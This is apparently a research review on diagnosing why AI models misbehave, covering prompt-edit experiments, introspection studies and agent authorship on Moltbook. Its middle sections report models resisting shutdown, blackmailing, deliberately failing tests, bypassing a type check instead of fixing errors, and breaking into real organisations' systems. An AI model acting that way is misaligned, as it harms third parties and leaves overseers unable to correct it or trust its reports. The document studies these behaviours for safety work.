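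The tools did affect the predictions. In one case, the natural-language autoencoder revealed a memorised association that wasn't apparent from the transcript alone. In the Twitch case, its descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that the model had thought of "xqc" on its own. Overall, the descriptions made the predictor more likely to predict that an edit would change nothing. That lowered accuracy from 73% to 63% on edits that worked and raised it from 74% to 81% on edits that didn't.

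Karvonen and colleagues think the main problem is that the tools describe the suspected cause and the behaviour but almost never the link between them. The natural-language autoencoder produced an explicit statement that one caused the other in 3 of the 479 cases where the link was real. Vaguer clues were common, but they mostly repeated what a reader could already see in the transcript.

The same kinds of tools had done well in earlier tests, in which researchers trained a model to have a hidden quirk. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), for example, contains 56 models with implanted behaviours, such as secret loyalties, that the models do not disclose when asked. An implanted quirk often shows up as a concept that is active inside the model but absent from the prompt. If a model has been trained to keep a word secret, an investigator can find the word by looking for such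 a concept. But when an ordinary prompt causes the behaviour, the cause is already in the prompt's text and does not stand out.

Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that the test has limits. Anyone who can run the target model can make the edit, so predicting the result has no practical value in itself. The tools matter most for questions that no clean edit can settle, such as whether a model privately suspected it was being tested. The behaviours in the test were also fairly simple, and more sophisticated ones may leave clearer traces. All three tools only read activations, and attribution graphs might do better because they show links between features. For now, Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating causal claims from activation-reading tools as "suggestive evidence" and checking them by experiment where possible. They also used CHIVE's data to train models to predict how edits would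 change their own behaviour.

### What else did the edit change?

Most disputes about counterfactual prompts concern the edit rather than the statistics. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on investigating bad behaviour by AI agents, lists three common faults in these edits. An edit can be incomplete, as when an experimenter deletes a hint from the prompt but leaves it in a file the agent will open. It can also change something besides the intended cause. Finally, it can seem to have no effect because another cause is still in place.

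An experiment with the model Kimi K2.5 illustrates the last fault. While improving an email asking investors for money, the model came across a legal review showing that the company's main client used its product to monitor an ethnic minority in Myanmar. It warned the investors in 65% of runs. Changing the country to Sweden lowered the rate only to 59%. But after the experimenters had removed most of the other reasons for concern, the same change lowered the rate from 19% to 3%. Someone who tested the country alone would have concluded that it was irrelevant.

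### The dispute over shutdown

Safety researchers have long worried that an AI system might resist being turned off, since almost any goal is harder to achieve after a shutdown. Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research ran what Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, calls the most comprehensive test so far. They gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, a message warned each model that requesting the next problem would run a script that shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

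Schlatter and colleagues then told the models to allow the shutdown. Resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When they clarified that the order applied even if it interrupted the task, Grok 4's resistance was still 67%. It fell to 2% when they wrote in the prompt that allowing shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction". They concluded that some leading models can resist shutdown and that this resistance can be difficult to eliminate.

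Rajamanoharan and Nanda, researchers at Google DeepMind, suspected a simpler cause. They built a similar environment for Gemini 2.5 Pro and read its reasoning, which often included concerns about failing the maths task or questions about whether getting round the shutdown was the real puzzle. They counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately requested the next problem, which triggered the shutdown. The model complied in 7% of runs at first, in 84% when they used the prompt to tell it in advance to allow a shutdown, and in all 1,000 runs when they also specified that this order came before everything else. It still complied every time when told it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model. The same instructions worked on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini.

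No resistance in 1,000 runs means the true rate in that setting is probably below 0.3%. But the final edit changed at least two things. It stated the priority, and it instructed the model to comply by requesting the next problem. The researchers added the instruction after noticing that Gemini sometimes stopped and did nothing, apparently treating this as the way to accept the shutdown. In another experiment, which is easier to interpret, they kept the original instructions but ordered the shutdown only after the model had finished the maths. All three models complied every time, so the resistance depended on the conflict between the order and the unfinished task.

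Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that the environment provides little evidence of a survival drive, though they did not rule one out. Critics answered that the concern did not depend on a separate drive, because safety researchers had worried from the start about models avoiding shutdown to finish their work. Current models also give explicit orders a lot of weight, so a model that obeys a clear order may still have a conflicting goal, and developers cannot write such an order for every harmful shortcut a future model might discover.

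Nanda replied that it matters where the goal comes from. If a model takes its goal from the prompt, its developer can add a limit in plain language and expect the model to respect it. A goal that the model carries from one task to another, against its instructions, would be much more dangerous. The critics thought this distinction less important, because a model that reasoned its way to avoiding shutdown in every new task would also be dangerous.

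The experiments support Nanda's narrower claim. They show that the resistance in this setting came from a task the user had assigned, and they give no evidence of a goal that persists without such a task. But the critics are right that this does not make the resistance a mere misunderstanding. On either account, a strong enough order will end the resistance, so adding more orders can't show which is right. Tests that give a model no task would be more informative. In Anthropic's 2025 blackmail scenarios, most models still blackmailed someone when the prompt gave them no goal and the only threat was replacement.

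Thorstad adds that the maths experiment covers one task with no serious harm at stake, and that most of the lasting resistance came from Grok 4, so he cautions against generalising. The prompt is also only part of the cause, because under the same instruction to allow shutdown, Grok 4 resisted in 72% of runs and GPT-5 in none, and that difference must come from the models. A behaviour can depend on a prompt and still express a disposition, meaning a tendency in the weights to act in a certain way in a certain kind of situation. If an edit removes a behaviour, the behaviour depended on something the edit changed, in that setting. Researchers have to try other settings to find out how widely the disposition applies, and run other models on the same prompt to find out whether it is peculiar to one model.

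### Misalignment or mistake

The distinction matters when a company catches an agent doing something alarming, such as deleting the code that monitors it. If the agent was confused, a filter that asks a person to approve deletions may be enough. If it meant to escape oversight, it would look for a way round the filter. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* calls the work of telling these two cases apart *model forensics*. It uses "misalignment" for a bad action the system knew was against the user's intent, and "mistake" for harm the system caused without realising it.

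A related conference paper, *Model Incrimination* (2026), proposes that investigators first read the model's written reasoning for hypotheses about why it acted, then test those hypotheses, mainly by editing the prompt or the environment. Written reasoning can be unfaithful, but this matters less when investigators use it only to form hypotheses. Because nobody knows the true motive, the standard of evidence is agreement between experiments that don't share the same weaknesses.

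In one case, the reasoning model Kimi K2 Thinking had to add an automatic type check to a code library and then commit a small file. A type check looks for mismatched kinds of data, such as text where a number should be. The library already contained many type errors, so the new check blocked the commit. The prompt required Kimi to fix the errors, but in 13% of runs it bypassed the check instead, often after remarking how much work the fixes would take.

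The investigators first asked whether Kimi was avoiding work. If it was, it should have taken the shortcut less often when there were fewer errors, and its rate did fall smoothly as the number of errors fell. If it had misunderstood the task, it should sometimes have recommended leaving the errors alone when asked about the same situation in the third person, but it never did. Having fewer errors also makes the task simpler in other ways, so the first result alone could reflect less confusion, but together the two results are good evidence that Kimi was being lazy.

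*Model Incrimination* then tested whether Kimi knew that the developer would disapprove. The researchers let Kimi choose how much of its work a reviewer would see, expecting it to pick the narrow option more often after taking the shortcut if it had something to hide. It did not. This evidence is weaker, because Kimi may have recognised the test, misunderstood the choice or been unwilling to hide what it had done. The paper therefore treats the laziness as established and the absence of misalignment as uncertain.

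*If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists ten alarming behaviours that turned out to have more innocent explanations. One comes from Hopman and colleagues' study of a scenario in which Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed someone who threatened to delete it. The prompt told the model to consider what its situation meant for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. Removing that instruction cut the blackmail rate from 86% to 18%. Together with Macar and colleagues' finding that sentences about self-preservation barely affected blackmail, this is good evidence that the prompt caused much of the behaviour.

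However, "innocent" is too generous here, because the instruction didn't mention blackmail, and telling a model to think about its goals shouldn't lead to it. The remaining 18% also needs explaining. The edit does show that the 86% figure is a poor estimate of how the model would behave under an ordinary prompt. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in reducing such behaviour in its original blackmail tests.

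### Did o3 fail on purpose?

Another case led to a public argument about how much an edit can prove. In it, a model takes an arithmetic test after reading a document warning that any model scoring above 50% will not be deployed and will be trained to forget arithmetic. Some models then deliberately give wrong answers. Forensics researchers read DeepSeek R1's reasoning and found that it often took the warning as a hint that the user wanted a low score.

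The researchers designed two sets of edits to remove this confusion without telling the model to do its best. One set deleted a sentence about testing whether the model could be deployed, marked the warning as a note for developers and made the document longer. The other moved the warning into a list of past changes and added a note that the policy still applied but the model was not supposed to see it. Deliberate failure fell from 60.5% to as little as 4.2% for R1 and from 31.6% to zero for OpenAI's o3. The researchers wrote that confusion fully explained both models' behaviour.

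A researcher who had worked on an earlier study of o3 disputed the forensics researchers' claim that confusion fully explained the model's behaviour. The earlier study had varied both the wording of the prompt and the consequence of a high score. With several versions of the prompt, o3 failed on purpose when a high score threatened its deployment or its abilities, but not when the consequences were unrelated to these. If o3 had simply read any warning as a request to fail, the type of consequence should not have mattered. The forensics researchers suggested that the opening sentence about deployment might have caused the difference, but the critic showed that the pattern remained in prompts without that sentence. They accepted that this answered their objection and withdrew their claim.

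The critic also argued that some combination of edits will make almost any misbehaviour disappear, so its disappearance proves little. The forensics researchers had a fair answer to part of this, since they developed the edits on R1 and applied them to o3 unchanged, without searching for a combination that worked. But a longer document with the warning in a list of past changes may also make the threat less noticeable. If so, the edits would reduce failure in a model aiming to be deployed as well as in a confused one. Varying the threatened consequence tests that motive more directly.

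The critic claimed only that a wish to avoid the consequences explained part of o3's behaviour. The forensics researchers agreed that this was plausible, but the two sides still disagreed about how strong the evidence was.

### Agents told that the internet was a simulation

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) described tests in which Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. The prompts set out a hacking exercise and stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. At first, Anthropic attributed the attacks mainly to this error, because the models regularly described the internet as part of the simulation in their reasoning.

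In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements. The new assessment also covered a fourth incident. In the case that worried the company most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used login details leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

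The investigators edited the evidence shown to Mythos 5 and restarted it from points in the transcript. If it had attacked only because it believed the environment was simulated, signs that the internet was real should have made it stop. With clearer signs, it acknowledged possible harm more often but acted much as before, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In the original run, it had sometimes written that its next step would work whether or not the environment was real.

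This is strong evidence that the model's stated belief was not the whole reason for its actions. It is less clear how much the earlier transcript contributed. The restarted model still had pages of its own reasoning in its context, and much of that reasoning treated the environment as simulated. Models tend to discount inserted text that doesn't fit what they have already written.

The investigators also showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the result of each tool call, without anything that came before. These copies were much more likely to recognise a real system than the model was during the incident. A company blog post, noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, reports rates of 79% of cases for the fresh copies and 1% of actions during the incident. Anthropic regards the difference as a sign of biased reasoning, in which the model interpreted evidence in whatever way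 allowed it to continue. But the fresh copies also lacked the original prompt, which contained a false assurance about the internet. Some of the gap may therefore come from the model trusting the prompt, and the comparison doesn't show how much.

Claude Opus 4.7 did similar things for a different reason. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack because the company shared the fictional target's name. When the investigators added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead significantly less often. An unreleased research model first decided that it was on a copy of the entire internet, then realised its error and stopped. When Anthropic restarted it from earlier points in the run, it continued the attack most of the time, which suggests that the original stop was not a sign of reliably good judgement.

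## Can a model tell what drove its own output?

Anthropic's first explanation of the hacking incidents relied on what the models had written about their own beliefs, and the company later withdrew that explanation. Investigators would still save a lot of work if they could trust a model's account of why it did something, because asking takes one question, while an experiment can take hundreds of runs.

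Recognising a piece of text as one's own is different from knowing what caused it. The survey agent could correctly say that it wrote "Immigration lowers support for the welfare state" without knowing that a sentence in the prompt had led it to that conclusion.

### Disowning a planted word

Many systems let a user or developer write the start of a model's reply. Researchers call this text a *prefill*, and the model continues from it as if it had written the words itself. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, used prefills to test whether Claude models could tell their own words from planted ones:

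1. Show the model a sentence and ask what word comes to mind.
2. Insert an unrelated word, such as "bread", as the model's reply.
3. Ask whether the model meant to say that word or said it by accident.

The models usually answered that "bread" was an accident. They could have worked this out by rereading the sentence and judging the word an unlikely response, or by using a trace in their earlier activations of what they had been about to say.

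Lindsey distinguished these explanations with *concept injection*, which adds a pattern representing a concept to a model's activations. To get the pattern for "bread", Lindsey recorded the activations for the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activations for the same prompt with other words in place of "bread". When Lindsey injected this pattern while the model was processing the sentence before the planted reply, Claude Opus 4.1 often accepted "bread" as intended. It made up a reason bread had come to mind.

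Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, injecting the matching concept made Opus 4.1 disown the planted word significantly less often. Injecting an unrelated concept served as a control, and injecting the matching one after the reply had no similar effect. Injection worked best slightly past the middle of the network. Of the nine Claude models tested, Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest effect, but many others showed it to some degree.

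The experiment is good evidence that these models use their earlier activations to judge whether a word was their own. It also shows that the judgement can be wrong, since Lindsey had planted the word in every case and the model claimed it as its own only because Lindsey had altered those activations.

In another test, Lindsey told the models that a researcher might inject a "thought" and asked whether they detected one. With the best settings, Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials, and the standard Claude models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. When Lindsey left out the explanation and asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, Opus 4.1 showed signs of recognising the concept in 2 of 50 trials. Sometimes it denied an influence that showed in its answer. After an injection of "ocean", it said that it detected no injected thought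 and added that the ocean remained calm.

### Mistaking a prompt for an injected thought

In Lindsey's test, every injection also made the trial unusual, so a model could succeed by noticing that something was odd without knowing what. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) added a condition in which the researchers told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a certain concept and injected nothing into its activations.

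Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, like Claude, detected real injections at a fair rate with few false alarms. But they also often reported an injection when only the prompt had changed. Singh and colleagues then offered "the text was manipulated" as a third possible answer, and the models still couldn't tell an influence in the prompt from one inside the network, even though the sentence responsible was visible. Llama tended to blame an injection, while Qwen tended to say that nothing had happened. The result may not hold for Claude, since they could not inject concepts into Anthropic's models.

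*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) makes a stronger case that detection involves more than a tendency to say yes. In Gemma3-27B, features in the layers after an injection respond to the disturbance and suppress later features that would otherwise produce the answer "no". Naming the concept relies on largely separate mechanisms. The base model, trained only to predict text, reported an injected thought about as often without an injection as with one. In OLMo, a model family with public checkpoints, the ability appeared after preference training, which teaches a model to favour one response over another.

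The ability may also be stronger than the models' answers suggest. Removing the internal direction associated with refusals raised Gemma's detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. However, the study's control trials did not include a prompt that pushed the model towards a concept, so a general sensitivity to anything unusual could still explain the results.

### Recognition in the model's predictions

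A model might also react differently to its own text without saying anything about it. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for such a reaction in the entropy of a model's predictions,

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v,$$

where $p_v$ is the probability of token $v$ coming next. With the natural logarithms used here, two equally likely tokens give an entropy of about 0.69, which is the same as one bit.

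Five models trained to act as assistants answered the same 20 prompts, and each model then processed all the answers. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on the other models' answers. This pattern would not arise just because one model's answers were easier to predict. The effect was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 in those with about 70 billion.

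The base version of Llama-3.1-70B had almost the same entropy on its assistant version's text as on other models' text. Checkpoints of OLMo-3-32B show which training stages produce the difference. After training on example responses, the model had lower entropy on its own text only when that text appeared as the assistant's turn. Preference training extended the effect to text in the user's turn and text with no role label, and reinforcement learning then strengthened it.

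Part of the explanation is surprise. If the next token in the text is $w$, its surprise is $S = -\log p_w$. When a model samples its own text in the ordinary way, the average surprise equals the entropy, so $S - H$ measures how much more surprising a token was than expected. G. and Lindsey found that the entropy of the following prediction changed roughly as

$$\frac{\Delta H}{H} \approx a\,\frac{S-H}{H} + \beta.$$

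The sensitivity $a$ was similar in the base and assistant versions. The constant $\beta$ was close to zero for ordinary web text but strongly negative in chats, where entropy fell even after a token that was exactly as surprising as expected. The models represent surprise internally, and pushing their activations towards high surprise raised the entropy of their predictions.

The assistant version of Llama also tended to settle on a topic before writing its first word. When asked to think of a food, it chose the same one much more consistently than the base model did. When the researchers started its reply with "Haggis is", its later predictions had higher entropy than when the same words followed a request to describe haggis. The base model showed the opposite pattern, perhaps because the inserted words narrowed a wide range of possible topics.

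G. and Lindsey then asked Llama directly whether someone had prefilled its answer. A transformer stores information about each earlier token, which its attention heads use when processing later ones. The researchers left the visible text alone but replaced the stored information for "think of a food" with that for "describe haggis". On the five topics where the model reliably detected a short prefill, the swap lowered the probability it gave to "prefilled" from between 0.56 and 0.99 to below 0.01 for four topics and 0.16 for the fifth. The reverse swap could make the model classify an answer it had written freely as prefilled, and did so at some point in the response for all eight topics.

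The swap worked even after the answer was complete, so the model evidently compares the answer with the stored request when someone asks about it. This comparison does not use the internal representation of surprise. It would be a poor way to detect a leading prompt, because a conclusion that follows the prompt fits the stored request well.

These experiments used short prompts and models well behind the current frontier. G. and Lindsey did not test how recognition works in an agent's context, which mixes the agent's own text with tool results and documents.

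### How often models notice edited text

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested newer models with trivial choices, such as between indie and blockbuster games. They kept only questions on which a model's preference was stable, then inserted text arguing for the other option into the model's reasoning, the start of its answer or an earlier turn. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 flagged 9% to 35% of these insertions, depending on where they appeared, and never flagged its own text. Under the most favourable questioning, it caught 95% of the insertions in its reasoning.

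Models often went back to their usual preference without flagging the inserted text. With edited reasoning, Opus 4.5 did not follow the inserted argument in 48.6% of cases. Across models and conditions, the correlation between detecting an insertion and resisting it was only 0.08, so a model that returns to its usual answer has not necessarily noticed the edit. An unfamiliar writing style mainly affected detection, while an unfamiliar opinion mainly affected resistance.

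On long transcripts of coding agents, the results depended heavily on the model. Claude Opus 4.5 distinguished its own runs from other models' runs well, although it sometimes relied on hidden formatting tags that the testing software had added by mistake. On ordinary chats, it did little better than chance. Claude Opus 4.6 disowned nearly all the runs, including most of its own successful ones. Gemini and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim successful runs than failed ones, so they seem to have confused whether they produced a run with whether it succeeded.

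When a model was only asked to continue an edited conversation, it almost never mentioned the edit, so a model's silence is weak evidence that it accepts the text as its own. This complicates experiments that replay a transcript with a few lines changed, because the model may respond to signs of tampering as well as to the intended change.

Models can also mistake someone else's text for their own reasoning. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) used probes trained to read which role a model internally assigns to each piece of text. It found that models represented passages written in the style of a model's reasoning as reasoning, even when the passages were labeled as the user's. This is compatible with the entropy results, because text can sound like reasoning without matching what a particular model would have written.

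### Predicting the effect of an edit

A model that can identify the cause of its answer should be able to predict what would happen without that cause. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models to do this, using the results of CHIVE, their automated pipeline for testing prompt edits. In each training example, a model saw one of its own transcripts and had to predict whether a particular edit would change its behaviour. The researchers determined the correct answer, yes or no, by running the edit. Qwen3-8B was trained on 36,824 examples and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on 40,368.

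The researchers then tested the models on planted hints, which the training had not targeted. In one test, users asked who was in the wrong in a personal dispute and gave their own opinion. In the other, a multiple-choice exam question came with a cue such as a professor's answer. The model's answer always agreed with the hint, and the model had to say whether removing the hint would change that answer, which it would in half of the cases. The accuracies in the table are calculated from the published rates of "yes" answers. Claude Opus 4.8 read the same transcripts as an outsider.

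| Who made the prediction | Qwen3-8B, disputes | Qwen3-8B, exam | Qwen3.5-397B, disputes | Qwen3.5-397B, exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model before training | 50% | 50% | 50% | 59% |
| The model after training | 86.5% | 65% | 55.5% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 77.5% | 82.5% | 64.5% | 79.5% |

Both models improved on both tests, which is impressive because earlier training of this kind had mostly generalised only from one sort of hint to another. But only Qwen3-8B beat the outsider, and only on the disputes. Even after training, the larger model rarely answered yes, doing so in just 11% of the disputes where the user's opinion had changed its answer. Its accuracy therefore understates how well it could rank the cases.

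The exam comparison somewhat favours Opus because hints that made no difference more often pointed to correct answers, which a strong model can recognise. On new CHIVE cases, which were more varied, both trained models performed about as well as Opus. They did slightly better than Opus when the researchers included the cases that their quality filters had removed.

### Asking for an explanation

Asking a model "Would removing this sentence change your answer?" is only useful to someone who already suspects the sentence. Karvonen and colleagues therefore also used the reports from the same investigations to train the models to explain their behaviour freely. They then asked "Why did you answer X?" about the hinted questions. They counted an explanation as correct if it attributed the answer to the hint when the hint had changed the answer, and did not do so otherwise.

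Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy rose from 59% to 68%, compared with 64% for Opus, but Qwen3-8B's did not improve. Before training, Qwen3-8B almost never mentioned the user's opinion on the disputes. After training, it attributed its answer to the opinion in 84% of the cases where the opinion had changed the answer and in 82% of those where it had not. The training made it mention the opinion more often but did not teach it to recognize when the opinion had changed its answer.

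These rates determine how much evidence such an admission provides. Suppose an investigator thinks it equally likely that the user's opinion did or did not change the answer. If Qwen3-8B attributes its answer to the opinion, the investigator should be only 51% confident that the opinion changed it (84 out of 84 + 82). The trained Qwen3.5-397B attributed its answer to the opinion in 61% of the cases where the opinion mattered and 31% of those where it didn't, so the same admission would raise confidence to about 66%. Opus attributed its answer to the opinion every time, so its admission provides no evidence.

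Karvonen and colleagues also gave the explanations to other models that had to predict the effects of prompt edits. This helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations described specific edits in confident terms but were often wrong about the effects.

### Does the model know more than an outsider?

A self-report adds evidence only if it is more accurate than what an outsider could infer from the same transcript. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines the *privileged access hypothesis* as the claim that a model asked suitable questions can access information about its own computation that outsiders can't reliably infer from its behaviour.

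Comparing a trained model with Opus isn't a fair test of privileged access, because Opus hadn't studied tens of thousands of examples of the trained model's behaviour. The standard test is to train a second model on the same examples. Karvonen and colleagues did this with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, using 23,944 examples about each. Llama predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, and vice versa, so they found no evidence of privileged access.

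Other studies did find that models have an advantage in predicting or explaining their own behaviour. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Binder and colleagues in which a model predicted its own behaviour in hypothetical situations better than a second model trained on the same data. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that models explained themselves better than other models could, including more capable ones, on three kinds of task, one of which was predicting the effect of removing part of the input. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested explanations from models without special training. A model's explanation of its decision helped outsiders predict its other decisions more than an explanation from a different model that had given the same answer.

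*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* found an advantage on hints, but Karvonen and colleagues found no advantage using the same pair of models, which makes the conflict hard to resolve. They suggest that the effect may be fragile, or that their more varied task needs more training data before an advantage appears. Binder and colleagues also found no advantage on hints, though with different models.

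Even if a model explains itself better than other models can, it may not be looking inward. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* also found that models explained others better when the two were more alike, and a model is most like itself. An investigator could still use the advantage, since what matters is the accuracy of the report. But if the advantage comes from similarity, a closely related model might do nearly as well as the original.

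Some apparent self-knowledge comes from clues that anyone can read. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) asked models to write a sentence and judge their own *temperature*, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), other models could judge the setting just as accurately from the prompt and the sentence. A model told to write a "crazy" sentence generally reported a high temperature whatever the setting was. But temperature is an unusual test case because it applies after the network calculates its probabilities, so the model can only infer it from the words it produced.

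Singh and colleagues examined a case closer to the choice between prompt and training. In an earlier study, models had learned from 30 examples to predict how strongly their own activations favoured a remembered fact or a contradicting statement in the prompt. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on only the names in each prompt, such as "France" and "Rome". The classifiers matched or beat the models. On one measure for Gemma 3 27B, they scored 57%, while the model had scored 48%.

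This result shows that the models could have succeeded without access to their own activations. Prompts override well-known facts less easily, so a model, like an outsider, could use the subject's fame alone to predict which source would determine its answer. The classifiers had many more training examples, though, so the result doesn't prove that the models relied on the names.

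## Can outsiders tell whether an agent was told to act?

People who come across an agent online usually see only what it posts. They can't edit its prompt and run it again, read its activations or check its written reasoning. To judge whether someone told it to act, they have to rely on signs such as the timing and wording of its posts.

This problem led to a public dispute in early 2026 over Moltbook, a discussion site modelled on Reddit that opened in late January for AI agents only. Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to tools and files it can read and edit. Within days, agents appeared to be discussing their own consciousness, inventing a secret language, calling humanity obsolete and founding a religion called Crustafarianism.

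*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) recounts the doubts that soon followed. The security firm Wiz found that anyone could access the site's database and that about 17,000 human accounts were behind a claimed 1.5 million agents. The news site 404 Media reported that the flaw let people post as any agent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several of the most viral screenshots either traced back to human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist. The Network Contagion Research Institute called the question of who had written what "fundamentally ambiguous". Li thought the timing of the posts could resolve some of the ambiguity.

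### Looking for a regular schedule

OpenClaw wakes each agent at regular intervals, in a cycle called the *heartbeat*. Moltbook's instructions originally told agents to check the site at intervals of at least four hours. Li reasoned that an agent left alone should post fairly regularly, while a person who prompts it at odd moments would break the rhythm. The measure of regularity is the coefficient of variation of the gaps between an account's posts,

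$$\text{CoV} = \frac{\sigma}{\mu},$$

where $\mu$ is the average gap and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. Suppose one agent's gaps are 3.8, 4, 4 and 4.2 hours. The average is 4 and the standard deviation about 0.14, so the CoV is 0.04. Gaps of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 14 hours also average 4, but their standard deviation is 5.8 and their CoV is 1.4.

Li treated a CoV below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy, one above 1 as a sign of human influence, and values in between as ambiguous. The data covered 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments from 55,932 agents over fourteen days. Li calculated the CoV from posts alone, because agents often comment in reaction to something, and required at least five posts per account. Only 9,838 accounts qualified; the other 82% posted too seldom to classify. Of those that qualified, 15.3% looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced and 29.9% were ambiguous.

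Li didn't know for certain how any account was operated, and so couldn't measure the method's error rate. Promotional language and the owners' profiles showed no significant association with timing. The main check therefore came from a security breach that took the site offline for 44 hours and reset every agent's login, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had human-influenced timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li's explanation is that people who were actively prompting their agents came back first.

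This check is weaker than it looks. The 36.9% doesn't match the 54.8% Li gives for all classified accounts, and the dates in the methods section imply a shutdown of about 68 hours. Elsewhere Li writes that agents running on the heartbeat resumed before their human operators did, which contradicts the explanation. An early return also shows only that an owner was paying attention, not that the owner dictated the posts.

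### Irregular timing without a human

A more serious problem is that an agent can post irregularly with nobody prompting it, because the heartbeat sets when it checks the site, not whether it posts. If an agent posts at each check with probability $p$, independently of its other decisions, the CoV of its gaps is $\sqrt{1-p}$. It would then be classified as autonomous only if it posted at more than three-quarters of its checks.

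Two events during Li's fourteen days also disrupted the schedule. First, the shutdown left a long gap in the record of any agent that posted both before and after it. Li describes removing gaps of under one second but not this one. Second, Moltbook changed its instructions on 5 February, shortening the interval from four hours to 30 minutes, as *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) found from archived copies of the site's files. The table applies Li's formula to imaginary agents that no human ever prompts.

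| What the agent does | CoV | Li's category |
|---|---|---|
| Posts every four hours | 0 | Autonomous |
| Checks every four hours and posts half the time, at random | 0.71 | Ambiguous |
| Posts every four hours (30 gaps), with one extra gap of 44 hours | 1.34 | Human-influenced |
| Posts every four hours for five days, then every 30 minutes for five days | 1.24 | Human-influenced |

The 54.8% therefore probably overestimates human prompting, though these examples don't show by how much. The long gap also affects the check based on the shutdown, because it would raise the CoV of any account that posted before the breach and again within six hours of the restart, no matter who ran it, but not the CoV of accounts created after the restart.

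Zerhoudi and colleagues also used the CoV but drew nearly the opposite conclusion from Li's. Of the 100 most active agents still running after 40 days, 99 had irregular timing. The median gap between actions was under four minutes, and for the busiest agent it was 0.012 seconds. They took this speed as strong evidence of automation, since no person works that fast. Unlike Li's, their sample includes comments and only the busiest accounts. Even so, the CoV alone can't distinguish a person who posts at odd moments from a script that works in bursts.

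Speed can show that software produced a post, but not who decided what the software should do. Lewis (2026), in *Autoreflection*, describes an agent called Dominus that posted a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds after its previous one. Lewis argues that such timing rules out human puppeteering. It rules out a person typing each comment, but someone could still have written the agent's instructions. In Li's clearest case of manipulation, which was just as mechanical, four accounts produced 131,399 comments, about a third of all those collected up to then, almost all on one day. When they commented on the same post, they usually did so within a minute of each other. Li concluded that one person controlled all four accounts, although their comments were more varied than single control would suggest.

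Estimates of human involvement on the site differ widely. *When AI Agents Teach Each Other* (2026) covers almost the same dates as Li and estimates that 15% to 20% of active posters had some human steering and that most of the rest were fully autonomous. The estimate is based on posting patterns and what agents' profiles disclosed, so it is no better tested than Li's.

### Where the viral posts came from

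Li also tried to trace six themes that had attracted attention. Li used a keyword search to find the earliest post on each theme, then looked at the timing of that author's posts. Li also measured how far the theme's share of posts fell after the shutdown, assuming that themes kept alive by human effort would fade. Agents used the phrase "my human" for their owners.

| Theme | First author's timing | Fall in share | Li's verdict |
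|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Probably human |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Probably human |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Probably human |
| Hostility to humans | Ambiguous | 7.2-fold | Probably human |
| "My human" | Unknown | 3.9-fold | Suggested by the site |
| Secret languages | Unknown | 1.6-fold | Unclear |

No theme began with a clearly autonomous account, and Li concluded that the viral stories were "overwhelmingly human-driven". But Li could classify only four of the accounts that started the themes, and just 15.3% of all classified accounts looked autonomous. A random sample of four accounts would contain no autonomous ones about half the time ($0.847^4 \approx 0.51$).

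The fall after the shutdown is not much better evidence. "My human" echoed a suggestion in Moltbook's own instructions, to "share something you helped your human with today", yet it faded more than three of the four themes that Li attributed to people did. Li also took the sophistication of the first consciousness post and the absurd humour of the first Crustafarian one as signs of human authorship, but language models can easily write both. Even if a person started a theme, agents may have taken it up without being told to. Li counted 14,783 posts and comments related to consciousness, and the first author's timing can't show whether people prompted the others.

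*Agents in the Wild*, by Zhang, Mei and colleagues, describes the religion and the site's early forms of government as spontaneous, but asks whether the agents were merely reproducing patterns from their training. It classed 9.92% of posts as favourable to humans and only 0.47% as hostile, so the alarming screenshots were unrepresentative, whoever wrote them.

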